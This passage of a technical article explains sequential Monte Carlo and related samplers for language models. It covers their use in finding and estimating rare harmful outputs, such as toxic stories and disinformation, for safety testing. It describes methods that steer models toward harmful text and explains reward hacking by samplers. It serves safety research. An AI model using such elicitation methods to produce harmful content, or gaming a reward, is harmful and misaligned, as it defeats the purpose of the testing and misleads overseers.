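Even with single tokens, scoring every option for the last one would be very slow, because the potential φ usually comes from a separate classifier or reward model that would have to run on 50,000 possible endings. Zhao and colleagues therefore train an approximate score for the last token and use it to draw that token. They then run the classifier or reward model only on the N finished outputs and correct the weights, so the estimate of Z stays unbiased.

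### Learning the twist by contrast

To train a network that approximates the optimal twist, Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning. It requires that at every length t the distribution πₜ, which is proportional to p0 × ψₜ, match the target's distribution over fragments. The loss adds up the mismatches:

L = Σ KL(σ(s₁…sₜ) ‖ πₜ(s₁…sₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Only two parts of each KL divergence depend on the scores. One is minus the average of log ψₜ under the target, and the other is the logarithm of the constant that normalises πₜ. The derivative of the second part is an average under πₜ. Training therefore changes the network's parameters in the direction

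Σ ( E_σ[∇ log ψₜ] − E_πₜ[∇ log ψₜ] ).

The positive term raises the scores of fragments that occur in outputs from the target distribution, while the negative term lowers the scores of fragments that are likely under the current scores. The terms cancel once the distribution defined by the current scores matches the target.

Suppose both openings in the example start with a score of 1. The current distribution is then the base model's, with 0.9 for algebra and 0.1 for the diagram, whereas the target gives each 0.5. The update lowers log ψ for algebra and raises it for the diagram, both with strength 0.4. It stops when the diagram's score is nine times algebra's.

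Training determines only this ratio. The learned scores could be the same if the two openings led to a correct answer with probabilities 0.001 and 0.009 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. This doesn't affect resampling, which compares fragments of equal length, but it means a contrastive score can't be read as the probability that an answer will be correct.

To estimate the negative term, one draws fragments from a proposal and weights them by their current scores. The positive term is harder, because it requires outputs from the very distribution that the method is meant to sample. Zhao and colleagues use three sources:

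- If φ is 0 or 1 and successes aren't too rare, rejection sampling gives exact examples. This is slow, but it happens only during training, and the trained scores make later sampling much faster.
- In tasks where the model must write a passage that leads to a given ending, exact examples are almost free. One lets the base model write a longer text and cuts it in two. The first part is then an exact sample of what could come before the second.
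- Otherwise one generates complete outputs with the current scores and weights them by the true potential. These examples are approximate and improve as the scores improve.

One complete example serves for every length, because cutting it off after t tokens gives a positive fragment of length t.

The third source can stall early in training. If φ can only be 0 or 1 and no output in a batch succeeds, all the weights are zero and the network learns nothing from that batch. With a success rate of one in 100,000 and batches of 1,000, about 99 in 100 batches would initially contain no successes. A graded potential, such as a classifier's probability that a text is toxic, avoids this because every output contributes to training.

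The loss uses the mass-covering direction of the KL divergence, which penalizes the network much more heavily than the reverse direction would for giving a promising fragment a score near zero.

For SMC, a score that is too high is a safer error than one that is too low. A high score only wastes computation on a hopeless fragment for a few steps, whereas a low score can permanently remove a good one. Zhao and colleagues hope their choice of loss prevents this early pruning, but they don't guarantee it. The protection is weaker when the positive examples are approximate, because it covers only the kinds of output that appear among them. For example, if no training example starts with a diagram, the network gets no signal to raise the score of fragments that do.

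### Three other ways to train it

Soft Q-learning trains the network to satisfy the recursion by penalising the squared difference between log ψ(x) and the logarithm of the average score one token later. For complete outputs, it compares log ψ with log φ instead. This needs no positive examples, but information about the ending reaches earlier tokens only step by step, through scores that may still be wrong.

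SIXO, a loss from 2022, trains a classifier to distinguish fragments of target outputs from fragments of base-model outputs. The odds from a perfect classifier equal σ(x)/p0(x), which is the optimal twist up to a constant. In the example, these odds are 0.5/0.9 for algebra and 0.5/0.1 for the diagram, again a ninefold difference. SIXO also requires positive examples, but its negative examples can come directly from the base model without reweighting.

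FUDGE, from 2021, trains a classifier to predict from a fragment whether the complete text will have the desired property. The base model has to write the completions, because otherwise the classifier would learn how likely another model is to produce the property. Unlike the contrastive method, FUDGE learns the actual probabilities, such as 0.1 or 0.9. But if the property is very rare, nearly all of the training examples lack it.

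In Zhao and colleagues' small-scale comparison, none of the four losses was best on all three tasks.

### Scores from models trained for something else

Training a twist function for each base model and each potential takes work, so many people use a score that already exists. For mathematics, the obvious candidate is a process reward model (PRM), whose estimate depends on the labels it was trained on. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) describes some PRMs trained on human annotations of individual steps and others trained on labels generated automatically by completing or searching onwards from a step.

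Human annotators judge whether each step is correct, so a PRM trained on their labels estimates how likely an annotator would be to accept a step. Labels can also come from completions, which estimate a fragment's value, meaning the probability that the model writing the completions will reach the right answer from there. If the model continues a fragment sixteen times and reaches the right answer four times, the label is 0.25. FUDGE also scores a fragment by its likely outcome.

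The correctness of a partial solution can differ widely from its value. Opening with algebra and opening with a diagram are both correct, so a perfect judge of correctness would give both full marks. All ten particles would then have equal weights, resampling would not help, and the expected number of correct answers would stay at 1.8 instead of rising to 5. Restating the problem is also correct, but it may not bring the solution any closer.

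If φ checks only the final answer, the optimal twist can also give a high value to a fragment with a wrong step, although a teacher would not. The model may have made an arithmetic slip that it usually notices two lines later, or a faulty argument may happen to end in the right number.

Sometimes it is enough to score an unfinished answer by whether its steps so far are correct. In the first section's example, each of ten steps was right with probability 0.8 and no later step could repair an error. After four steps, every fragment without an error has the same chance of success, 0.8⁶ or about 26 per cent, and every other fragment has none. Correctness so far is therefore the optimal twist up to a constant. This no longer holds if some correct beginnings are more likely than others to lead to a right answer, or if the model can repair its mistakes.

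Scoring unfinished answers by their correctness instead of their value only makes SMC less efficient. In mathematical applications, however, the same PRM often scores the finished answers too, and using more particles won't remove the errors in those final scores.

A second option is to ask a general language model to judge the fragment. Loula and colleagues list criticism by another language model as one signal that could guide code generation, although none of their four tasks uses it. The score measures correctness if the judge is asked whether the last step is correct, and is a forecast if the judge is asked how likely the attempt is to succeed. When forecasting, the judge may answer according to how well it could continue the fragment itself, and the base model may be much weaker. One can test this by having the base model complete each of a sample of fragments many times and comparing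 its success rates with the judge's ratings. The same test works for a PRM.

The score that needs the least extra computation is the base model's probability for the fragment, because it has already been calculated. It measures how typical the text is for that model. In the example it would favour algebra, the less successful opening. The particles already follow p0, so scoring them by p0 again squares each probability, and algebra's share rises from 90 to about 99 per cent. Methods that target the power distribution deliberately apply this preference to whole answers, on the assumption that the answers most probable under the model are more often right.

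The score can come from a larger model, whose probabilities contain information that the base model lacks. Chegini and Feizi let a small model write several candidate chunks of fixed length. The larger model scores each chunk by its average log-probability per token, and the algorithm appends the highest-scoring chunk. A second version, which generally worked better, subtracts the small model's average log-probability from each score before choosing.

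In SMC terms, if the small model is the proposal and the large model is the base model, the importance weight of a chunk is its probability under the large model divided by its probability under the small one. Subtracting the log-probabilities gives the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the length. Resampling with the full ratio would steer the particles towards what the large model would have written. So this score, too, estimates neither correctness nor value, and it helps to the extent that the large model is better at mathematics.

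The results fit that interpretation. With two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B as the writer and Qwen2.5-72B as the scorer, average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks was within 0.4 percentage points of the larger model's own answers and within 1.5 points of a search guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM. With a 1.5-billion-parameter writer, a 32-billion-parameter scorer and 32 candidates per step, the likelihood score reached 69.6 per cent on MATH, against 69.8 per cent for the PRM, and 39.0 per cent on Minerva Math, against 32.4 per cent. Both searches always keep the top candidate and never resample, so the comparison doesn't settle which score would work better in SMC.

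Likelihood scores also have a length bias. When Chegini and Feizi divided solutions into natural reasoning steps, the large model gave longer steps higher probabilities even after averaging per token, so a search over these steps would have favoured long ones regardless of quality. Chunks of equal length avoid this bias, and accuracy was about the same with 10 tokens per chunk as with 20. Scoring only complete answers worked much worse. On MATH, when the large model's likelihood was used to choose among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's finished solutions, accuracy fell from 55.8 to 52.6 per cent as the number of candidates grew.

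## Can it find and measure rare harmful outputs?

When φ marks harmful text, one run of sequential Monte Carlo gives safety testers examples of that text in the final particles and an estimate, Ẑ, of how often the model produces such text in response to the prompt.

The obvious alternative is to draw N answers from the base model and count the harmful ones. If the true probability is p, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

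√((1 − p) / (Np)).

If the probability p of a harmful answer is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million answers, roughly 100 of them harmful. At 200 tokens per answer, that is 20 billion tokens for a single prompt. A tester who stops after a million answers has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Probabilities this small still matter for a widely used model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If one reply in a million were harmful, ChatGPT would produce more than 2,500 harmful replies a day.

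### Bounding the probability from both sides

If counting takes too much compute, it can't be used to check a more efficient estimate either. Zhao and colleagues therefore derive lower and upper bounds on log Z that SMC can compute.

The lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs, which never exceeds log Z, as explained earlier. The upper bound, which is never below log Z, is the same average over runs that include one exact sample, meaning an output drawn from the target distribution itself rather than an approximation to it. In these runs, one of the N particles must follow the exact sample token by token, and every round of resampling keeps at least one copy of it. The other N − 1 particles are sampled and resampled as usual.

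This works because the exact sample changes how often each possible run occurs. A run R that has probability q(R) in the ordinary algorithm now has probability q(R) × Ẑ(R)/Z, so runs that overestimate Z become more frequent and runs that underestimate it become rarer. With both averages taken over ordinary runs, this gives

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z ≤ E[(Ẑ/Z) log Ẑ].

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, the second because x log x is convex.

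Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and we use plain importance sampling from the base model with N = 100. About 90 per cent of ordinary runs contain no harmful answer. Their estimate is 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the lower bound is useless. A run with an exact sample contains at least one harmful answer, so its estimate is at least 0.01, which is ten times the true value. With N = 10,000, the upper bound is only about 5 per cent too high.

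The distance between the bounds also measures how good the samples are. The gap below log Z is the KL divergence from one distribution over runs to the other, and the gap above it is the divergence in the opposite direction. Picking a single output from a run discards information, which cannot increase a KL divergence. The distance between the bounds is therefore at least KL(q‖σ) + KL(σ‖q), where q is now the distribution of the algorithm's output. If the bounds nearly meet, that output is almost an exact sample from σ.

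The sampler's own outputs can't replace the exact sample. Suppose harmful answers are half insults and half threats, and the sampler almost never writes threats. Ordinary runs will usually give about half of Z, and a tester can't tell from them that threats are missing. Half of all exact samples, however, are threats. A threat gets an enormous weight because the proposal gives it so little probability, which pushes the upper bound far above the lower one. If the tester used the sampler's own outputs instead, nearly all of them would be insults, and both supposed bounds would be near half of Z.

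This requirement limits the method where it would be most useful. Unless the task supplies exact samples, the tester has to get them by rejection sampling, which takes a million answers on average for a one-in-a-million event. Estimating the probability by counting would still take a hundred times as many. But for harm that nobody has yet drawn from the model, only the lower bound is available.

### The toxic-story test

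Zhao and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, the small story generator, with the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". They counted a story as toxic if a classifier gave it a probability above 99 per cent of being toxic. Stories very rarely met this threshold.

The experiments combined each of two proposals, the base model and the twist-induced proposal, with each of two sampling methods, importance sampling without resampling and SMC. The twists were trained by contrastive learning on approximate examples because exact ones were scarce.

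| Proposal | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Usually found no toxic story | Bounds met, but only with a large number of particles |
| Twist-induced | Bounds met with far fewer particles | About the same as without resampling |

With the twist-induced proposal, the bounds met using orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling only when the effective sample size was low gave similar results to resampling at every step.

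So the gain in this test came from the learned score. Resampling used that score inefficiently, because it can only favour a step towards a toxic story after the base model has happened to take one, whereas the twist-induced proposal makes that step more likely in the first place. Once the proposal had used the score, the particles' weights contained little further information for resampling to use. Strictly speaking, the most efficient method in the test was importance sampling with a well-trained proposal.

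Resampling may still be needed in other settings, because this test used one prompt and a very small model, and the learned scores were evidently good. Worse scores leave more errors for later rounds of resampling to correct. Resampling also remains the main option for whole reasoning steps, where nobody can compute the twist-induced proposal.

### How closely different samplers match the target

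The bounds have a second use. Any sampler q whose probabilities one can compute has the divergence

KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log(q(s) / (p0(s)φ(s)))] + log Z,

and the only unknown part is log Z. Once the bounds have pinned it down, Zhao and colleagues can compare SMC's proposals with models that someone has fine-tuned for the same target. They tested two such methods. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a model to minimise KL(σ‖q), the mass-covering direction. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises the mode-seeking KL(q‖σ) here.

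Each cell of the table gives KL(q‖σ) first and KL(σ‖q) second, and lower is better for both. The first four rows are for twist-induced proposals that differ only in how the twists were trained.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
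| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

For toxic stories, φ was now the classifier's probability rather than a strict threshold. A divergence KL(σ‖q) of 1.07 means that outputs drawn from the target σ are typically about 2.9 times as probable under σ as under the sampler q. For FUDGE's 2.00, the factor is 7.4. PPO had the lowest divergence in the direction it optimises, but it covered the target less well than contrastive learning or DPG. Coverage, which KL(σ‖q) measures, matters more to a tester looking for unknown kinds of harm. Contrastive learning and DPG performed about equally, since the differences between them are about as large as the reported errors.

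In the review task, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" and the target favoured one-star reviews. Contrastive learning was best in both directions. It did clearly worse than DPG on infilling, where the model had to write 15 tokens that lead to a given 10-token continuation, with results averaged over 2,000 continuations. The infilling task itself provides exact samples. DPG learns from them directly, whereas the contrastive loss also needs negative examples, which it can only approximate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not. Exact samples of rare harmful outputs are usually unavailable.

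All these figures are for a single draw from a proposal, without resampling. They show that a twist can steer a frozen model about as well as fine-tuning does, at least at this scale, but they are not evidence that resampling helps.

### From tiny models to larger ones

Twist training can stall when harmful outputs are too rare to learn from. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* addresses this by repeatedly retraining the base model on its own steered outputs, to bring it closer to the target distribution.

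*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling without twists or resampling. It creates an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which shifts the network's internal activations in a chosen direction. The unsafe version writes complete answers, and importance weights correct for the difference between the two models. According to the paper, the estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough for a probability of around one in 10,000. If the same factor applies to this example, those 500 samples are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 plain ones, which would contain at most one harmful answer on average. The estimate would then be good to an order of magnitude and not much better.

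Liu and colleagues instead use weighted ensemble sampling, which physicists have used since 1996 to simulate rare molecular events. The unmodified base model generates all the text. N unfinished answers start with a weight of 1/N each. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm sorts them into groups and continues about the same number of answers from each group, whatever the group's total weight. Within each group, it draws the answers to continue in proportion to their weights, then divides the group's total weight equally among those drawn. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

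Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look suspicious. The algorithm fills 50 places with copies of those two and 50 with copies drawn from the other 98. The 50 suspicious copies share a weight of 0.02, so each has 0.0004, while each of the 50 harmless-looking ones has 0.0196. If five of the suspicious copies and none of the others end in harmful text, the estimated probability of harmful text is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The first round increases the number of suspicious answers 25-fold without changing their total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however badly the algorithm forms the groups.

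The groups do affect the variance. Each group should contain answers that are about equally likely to end in harm, but a classifier applied to a short fragment mostly measures the harm already in it. Liu and colleagues therefore first group the answers by the model's internal activations, which can carry early signs of how a text will continue, and switch to the classifier's score at a later checkpoint. Grouping by activations requires access to the model's internals but no training.

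They compared the methods on TinyStories-33M with 14,336 samples per run. The table shows one prompt, for which a very large plain sample gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The last row follows from the formula at the start of this section.

| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that found nothing | Toxic share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 44.7% |
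| Importance sampling from an unsafe model | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 45.0% |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then classifier | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% |
| Plain sampling, calculated | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 0.001% |

The special methods were better at finding harmful outputs than at measuring their probability. All four found toxic stories in most runs, which plain sampling would rarely do. But only the weighted ensemble with activations estimated the probability more precisely than plain sampling with the same budget, and plain sampling could match its precision with about 2.2 times as many samples. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for twisted SMC, so it was less precise than plain sampling on this prompt. A sampler can produce plenty of harmful text and still estimate its probability badly if it produces some kinds of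 harm too rarely. When one of those kinds does appear, it gets a very large weight and the estimate jumps.

The average estimates cannot be used to rank the methods either. The reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576, so its standard error is about 28 per cent. The weighted ensemble in the table is also the best of several versions tried on that prompt, and another version was no more precise than plain sampling.

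The second test used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, with prompts that ask for harmful help and 1,024 samples per run. For a prompt about disinformation, the reference probability was 2.6 per cent. Twisted SMC estimated 1.2 per cent on average and the weighted ensemble 2.2 per cent. For a prompt about illegal goods, with a reference probability of 0.25 per cent, twisted SMC found no harmful outputs in five runs, while the weighted ensemble estimated 0.31 per cent. Only 1.6 per cent of twisted SMC's outputs for the disinformation prompt were harmful, a lower share than the base model produces, so the learned scores evidently failed to steer sampling towards harmful outputs. The training data, a few hundred harmless answers and a handful of harmful ones, may have been too small.

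These events are not very rare, though. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, plain sampling with 1,024 answers gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, the same as the spread reported for the weighted ensemble. For the illegal-goods prompt, the weighted ensemble's spread was less than half of what plain sampling would give, but it was measured over only five runs. It is not yet known how these methods perform on a large model when harmful outputs occur once in a million answers.

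Testers who only want examples can drop the weights. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, generate answers in stages, expanding the set and then selecting a varied subset to continue. On several open models, the method reached success rates comparable to those of large-scale independent sampling with 8 to 29 per cent of the computation. It also found more varied failures than independent sampling or a diverse form of beam search. But because the selection favours variety, the share of harmful answers in the final set doesn't estimate their probability.

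### Raising the threshold in stages

Multilevel methods break one rare event into several common ones. If L₁ < L₂ < … < τ are increasingly strict thresholds for a harm score r, then

P(r ≥ τ) = P(r ≥ L₁) × P(r ≥ L₂ | r ≥ L₁) × … × P(r ≥ τ | r ≥ L_m₋₁).

A probability of one in a million can be split into six factors of one in ten, and a few hundred samples can estimate each factor. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, published in August 2026 by four of the five researchers behind the weighted ensemble work, combines this idea with learned twists. Liu and colleagues classify it as a method that learns a proposal, but their experiments above use the original twisted SMC.

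*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the multilevel idea to prompts. In its method, RARETRAP, a particle is a whole prompt, not an unfinished answer. The model answers each prompt in full before the algorithm scores it, so the algorithm doesn't have to forecast how an answer will end. The method needs only the model's answers, so it can be used on commercial systems.

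Estimating probabilities requires a rule for how likely each prompt is. RARETRAP draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a 40-token prompt through a fixed mapping built from a surrogate model's token representations. It tests 1,000 prompts generated this way and keeps the 100 with the most extreme answers. It then runs 900 more tests by making small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, rejecting any change whose answer falls below the current threshold. It repeats this until enough answers pass the final threshold. If 335 of 1,000 pass after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000.

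That was the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, after 3,700 tests. The event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, at its highest setting, the probability was 1.3 per cent, and in nearly all of these cases hidden reasoning used up the whole budget before any visible text appeared. Across ten open models, with prompts from the same surrogate, the probability ranged from 0.13 per cent to 100 per cent. Such answers waste computation, as does endless repetition, the other behaviour Eshra and colleagues measured. Neither is harmful content, but the method could use a harm score in the same place.

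The results depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. For one nine-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the probability of an overlong answer was 54.5 per cent when the prompts came from the model's own token representations and 0.9 per cent when they came from those of Qwen3-0.6B. The 40-token prompts chosen this way also look little like what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use. They contrast their approach with OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which use realistic conversations but can't measure very rare events.

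They also ran plain sampling in four configurations, and in each one the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 per cent interval from plain sampling. They do not claim that the estimates are accurate for probabilities much smaller than these. They warn that ties, such as several answers of exactly the same length, can bias the estimate.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

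If the true probability of a harmful output is 10⁻⁵, an estimate of 10⁻⁷ has a negligible absolute error, but anyone using it to plan for a billion queries would expect 100 harmful outputs instead of 10,000. Researchers therefore prefer measures of relative error. Many of these use the logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate, so they are undefined when the estimate is exactly zero, which is common when sampling rare events.

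Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, with ε negligible, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low give the same loss. At α = 2, the low estimate gives almost five times the loss of the high one. With suitable weighting, the loss depends almost entirely on the ratio p/q, so the most common events don't dominate an average over events of very different rarity.

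Parulekar and Liu's experiments follow the setting of *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which estimates the probability that a random input makes a small model output one particular token. The probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They introduced a multilevel method that moves through the network's internal activations instead of through texts, and compared it with an earlier method that extrapolates from ordinary activations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods were nearly equal on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

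This applies to SMC too, because its estimate can be too low in most runs even though it is unbiased, as in the earlier example with reversed scores. A developer who runs such a test once and gets zero may conclude there is no risk. Besides the average, it helps to report how often a method returns zero and how much its runs vary, as Liu and colleagues do.

### What the classifier counts as harm

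For rare events, the probability that a classifier flags an output can be far from the probability of harm. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and the classifier flags it, along with one in every 10,000 harmless answers. Then Z, the probability of a flag, is about 101 in a million, and 99 per cent of the flagged answers are false alarms. A better sampler would find flagged answers faster and estimate Z more precisely, but the same share of them would be false alarms.

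Testing the sampler on an event that needs no classifier separates its errors from the classifier's. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) does this in some of its TinyStories experiments by looking for stories with an unusual readability index, a standard measure of text complexity. In safety work, people have to read some of the flagged outputs. If they draw these in proportion to their final weights and find that a third are actually harmful, the probability that an output is both flagged and harmful is about Z/3. Reading flagged outputs does not measure how much harmful text the classifier misses.

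Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when someone revises the definition of harm after sampling. For another TinyStories prompt, they lowered the required toxicity score from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and rescored the stored outputs without generating new ones. Twisted SMC's estimate had been within 8 per cent of the reference under the strict definition but was now 61 per cent too low, and importance sampling from an unsafe model did about as badly. Both methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that the new definition includes. The weighted ensemble, which draws all its text from the base model, was off by between 1 and 14 per cent, depending on how it formed its groups.

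## Can it make a model's outputs safer?

Developers can use these methods for safety by steering each answer while the model generates it, which adds computation to every answer. They can instead use a sampler to find bad outputs and then train the model to produce them less often, which adds computation only once.

### Steering each answer

Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the classifier approves 20 harmful and 9,702 good ones. Conditioning on its approval therefore reduces the share of harmful answers to about 0.2 per cent. Rejection sampling achieves this with an average of about 1.03 draws per approved answer.

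SMC adds almost nothing here. Running even two particles takes about twice as much compute as generating one answer, and a perfect sampler would still leave 0.2 per cent of answers harmful, because the target distribution includes the harmful answers that the classifier misses. A classifier that caught 99 per cent of harmful answers would reduce the remaining harm tenfold with almost the same number of draws.

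Resampling helps more when acceptable outputs are rare, for example after a prompt designed to make the model misbehave. But unsafe outputs that the classifier misses then also make up a larger share of those it accepts. The table shows the same classifier applied to three prompts.

| Harmful share of the base model's answers | Draws per approved answer | Harmful share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|
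| 2% | 1.03 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 98% | 8.5 | 83% |

This classifier lets through one harmful answer in ten, so rejection sampling needs at most about ten draws on average. If it caught 99.99 per cent of harmful answers, the last row would change to 50 draws and 0.5 per cent harm, and a more efficient sampler would be worth having. SMC therefore helps most when a prompt gets the model to produce mostly harmful answers but the classifier still catches nearly all of them. Even then, the developer could have the system refuse, which would take less compute.

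A graded reward with potential exp(βr) also makes the sampler vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without the quality that the scores should measure. If one output in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores ten points above everything else, then with β = 1 its weight is about 22,000 times that of an ordinary output. Nonsense then makes up 69 per cent of the target distribution, and a perfect sampler would return it that often. Best-of-4 would return it in only 0.04 per cent of cases, because it rarely draws it. Best-of-N is also vulnerable when N is large enough, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that provably avoids reward hacking.

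### What the steering experiments found

Few experiments test particles directly as a safety filter, and the closest ones use related methods. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) removed toxic language by banning a list of expressions. The model first writes a whole sentence. The method then computes, for each position, how likely every other token would be given the rest of that sentence. It treats the positions as independent so that it can draw a nearby sentence that is certain to contain no banned expression. In the paper's example, "He's full of" followed by a swear word becomes "He's full time employed". Because the independence assumption distorts the probabilities, the method weights the new sentences by their probability under the original model and resamples them.

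This resampling works on complete sentences, so it is importance sampling with a well-designed proposal, not SMC. It reduced toxicity more than similar methods and avoids the dead ends caused by blocking one token at a time, but it cannot detect an insult made of permitted words.

Several newer experiments use diffusion language models, which start from text with hidden or scrambled tokens and restore it over many steps. A particle is then a partly restored text. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (2025) tested such a model, LLaDA-8B, on the 15 most toxic prompts from a standard collection, with 20 outputs per prompt. Repeated refinement guided by a reward brought the share of toxic outputs below 10 per cent at four times the usual computation, and did better than the other methods compared. The model sometimes lowered its toxicity score by presenting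 the sentence as a quotation. Whether that makes the text less harmful depends on what it quotes. Fifteen prompts are too few to show how well the method works in general.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the number of draws that rejection sampling needs. At each step, the method draws a continuation from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), where v estimates the logarithm of the optimal twist and B is an upper limit on v. A single limit for all texts wastes many draws, because v is far below it for most texts. The method therefore learns a separate limit for each unfinished text and allows v to exceed it with a small probability δ. A smaller δ makes the samples more accurate but requires more draws.

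On LLaDA with a fixed prompt, this matched the rewards of best-of-N with 20 to 40 per cent fewer calls to the model. Madhow and colleagues also point out that best-of-N and SMC at least double the computation, since they need at least two samples or particles, whereas rejection sampling can improve the reward with much less computation. The first row of the table shows this case.

If good outputs are rare, the base model is a poor proposal and most particles soon have negligible weights. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) addresses this with nested SMC, which generally draws several candidates for each particle's next step and uses them to approximate a better proposal. The extra candidates take more compute per particle.

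### Training on the outputs that the sampler finds

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble removing rare failures. It samples outputs from the current model and lowers the probability of those with poor rewards, so it can only act directly on failures it samples. If one output in 100,000 is bad and each training step uses 250 outputs, a bad one is sampled and corrected about once every 400 steps, and less often as the model improves.

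Three of the four researchers who introduced twisted SMC for language models have proposed a remedy called RePULSe. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, add a second term to the usual loss:

L = −E_p[r(s)] + λ E_σ[log p(s)], with σ(s) proportional to p(s) exp(−βr(s)).

Here p is the model being trained. The first term raises the average reward. The second lowers the probability of outputs drawn from σ, which gives more weight to outputs that have low rewards and that the model is fairly likely to produce. Because σ depends on p, it shifts to the remaining failures during training. Each update treats σ as fixed.

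To sample from σ, RePULSe trains a second language model, q, to write bad outputs. It draws several complete outputs from q and gives each the importance weight p(s) exp(−βr(s)) / q(s). It is not SMC, because it doesn't resample unfinished outputs. It does take contrastive learning from twisted SMC, and it defines the twist as the ratio of q's probability for the latest token to p's, so it doesn't have to run a separate twist network during generation. But the average of that ratio over the next token, weighted by p, is 1 after every beginning, so the ratio doesn't indicate which beginnings are promising and would be of little use for resampling.

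For the second term, Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad samples, rewarding each according to how it compared with their average. The model learned to write the least bad of the bad outputs. Lowering the probability of all the bad samples worked better.

The first experiment was small enough to check exactly. DistilGPT2, a small model from 2019, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the total probability of bad outputs but then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, much further, with nearly the same average reward.

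The larger experiments trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some adversarial:

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| An output is bad if its reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Test outputs per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

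The baselines were PPO, the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad samples from p instead of q. All methods could generate the same number of outputs in training. RePULSe needs outputs from two models, so it made half as many updates to p.

RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between the frequency of bad outputs and the average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the smaller setting, the advantage appeared where bad outputs were already rare. The version without the learned proposal q did worse, which suggests that q accounts for at least part of the gain.

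The trade-off remains. If bad outputs are still possible at the optimum of training with that penalty, a model that produces fewer of them must have a lower return. A larger λ reduces bad outputs but lowers the return more. The best values of λ were usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

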